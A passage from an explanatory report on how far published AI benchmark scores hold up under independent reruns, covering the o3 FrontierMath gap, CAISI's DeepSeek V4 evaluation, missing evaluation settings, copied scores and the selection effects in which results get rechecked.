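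Epoch AI also gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. As a result, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. There is no evidence that this affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but readers can check because Epoch AI publishes the model outputs for this test.

The gap for OpenAI's o3 was larger. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which most rivals scored about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which created and runs the test, measured about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives two possible reasons, without attributing them to either organisation: OpenAI's December result came from a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since then.

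Either change could have contributed to the gap, but the two percentages don't show how much each did. Noise alone is an unlikely cause, because scores of 25% and 10% would be about four standard errors apart even with only 200 problems in each set. As in the Llama 4 leaderboard case, people who read the headline score and then used the released model may not have been using the model that produced that score. OpenAI also commissioned FrontierMath and owns its content, as Crouse points out, so the test wasn't fully independent of the developer.

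These gaps are old, and newer models have long since passed both scores. There is a more recent disagreement about DeepSeek V4. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's own evaluations put the model level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's evaluations, some of which aren't public, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sides used different sets of benchmarks, so this isn't a rerun of DeepSeek's scores. Those scores could all be accurate while DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks makes the model look better than it is, or CAISI's choice could make it look worse.

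### What developers publish

A fair rerun needs the original settings, which developers seldom provide. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some developers may have published settings that never reached the database, but an outside group would still have to find them.

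The same gaps weaken the SPAR study, because Donahue's final check compares how each side ran the test and is unreliable if one side didn't report this.

Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Only four mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a released model was typical of its training method or unusually good. The count covers only training runs, which are very expensive to repeat, so it doesn't show how often developers repeated an evaluation.

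Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party, four of the 14 published before 2024 and four of the 26 published since. Eight reports reran all the models they compared against under one setup, as the report on Mistral 7B did. Another 22 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Copying can make a single measurement look like several. If a developer publishes an inflated score and five rivals copy it into their tables, a reader will find six reports that agree, even though none of the rivals reran the evaluation.

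Two language models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that every supporting quotation was in the text, but no person has checked the coding. The two coders agreed well on these questions, and a few errors wouldn't change the overall findings. The sample probably makes the field look better than it is, because Türkoğlu could include only models whose documentation linked to a paper, and another 80 architectures had no such link.

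### Which scores get rerun?

In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Among results that more than one organisation had reported, 51.9% differed by more than a 5% threshold. That figure counts differences in either direction, so it doesn't show that developers' scores were higher. It also combines large and small tests, and scores on small tests vary more by chance. If the threshold means 5 points, two honest single runs of the noisy 30-item test described earlier would differ by more than that 59% of the time, compared with about 3% for the 500-item version.

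Outside groups don't choose this small share at random. Epoch AI gives priority to leading models from the main laboratories, and it can run only models that outsiders can use. When a test would be too expensive to run, it collects other organisations' results instead. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* adds that the numbers people cite most often don't come from the public benchmarks that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis rerun.

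Reruns probably make published scores look more reliable than they are, because the scores rerun most often are the ones developers expect to be checked. Large developers know that outsiders will soon test their flagship models on GPQA Diamond, so they have little to gain from a score that won't hold up. A small research group that publishes a mathematics result for a modified open model has less reason to expect a check. When Hochlehnert and colleagues checked such models, several of the claimed improvements disappeared. Long tasks with elaborate scaffolds also get fewer reruns because they cost more, even though their scores depend more on the setup.

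News coverage, by contrast, can make the typical gap look larger than it is. Suppose outside groups rerun 200 honest scores, and noise and differences in settings produce gaps with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. About five of the published scores will beat their reruns by more than 8 points, and those five gaps will average 9.5 points. If journalists cover only those five, readers will see only large gaps in which the published score was higher. The gaps for o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are real, but they drew attention because they were large, so they can't show how large a typical gap is.

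A random sample of published scores would avoid both problems, and it could be fairly small if developers shared their settings. If run noise matched the estimate from Epoch AI's table, rerunning about 50 scores once each with exactly the same settings would give an 80% chance of detecting an average inflation of 1 point. If the gaps varied as much as those in the SPAR study, where the two scores being compared often came from different setups, the same test would need about 900 scores. Even then, it couldn't show whether the extra point came from selection or from the settings.
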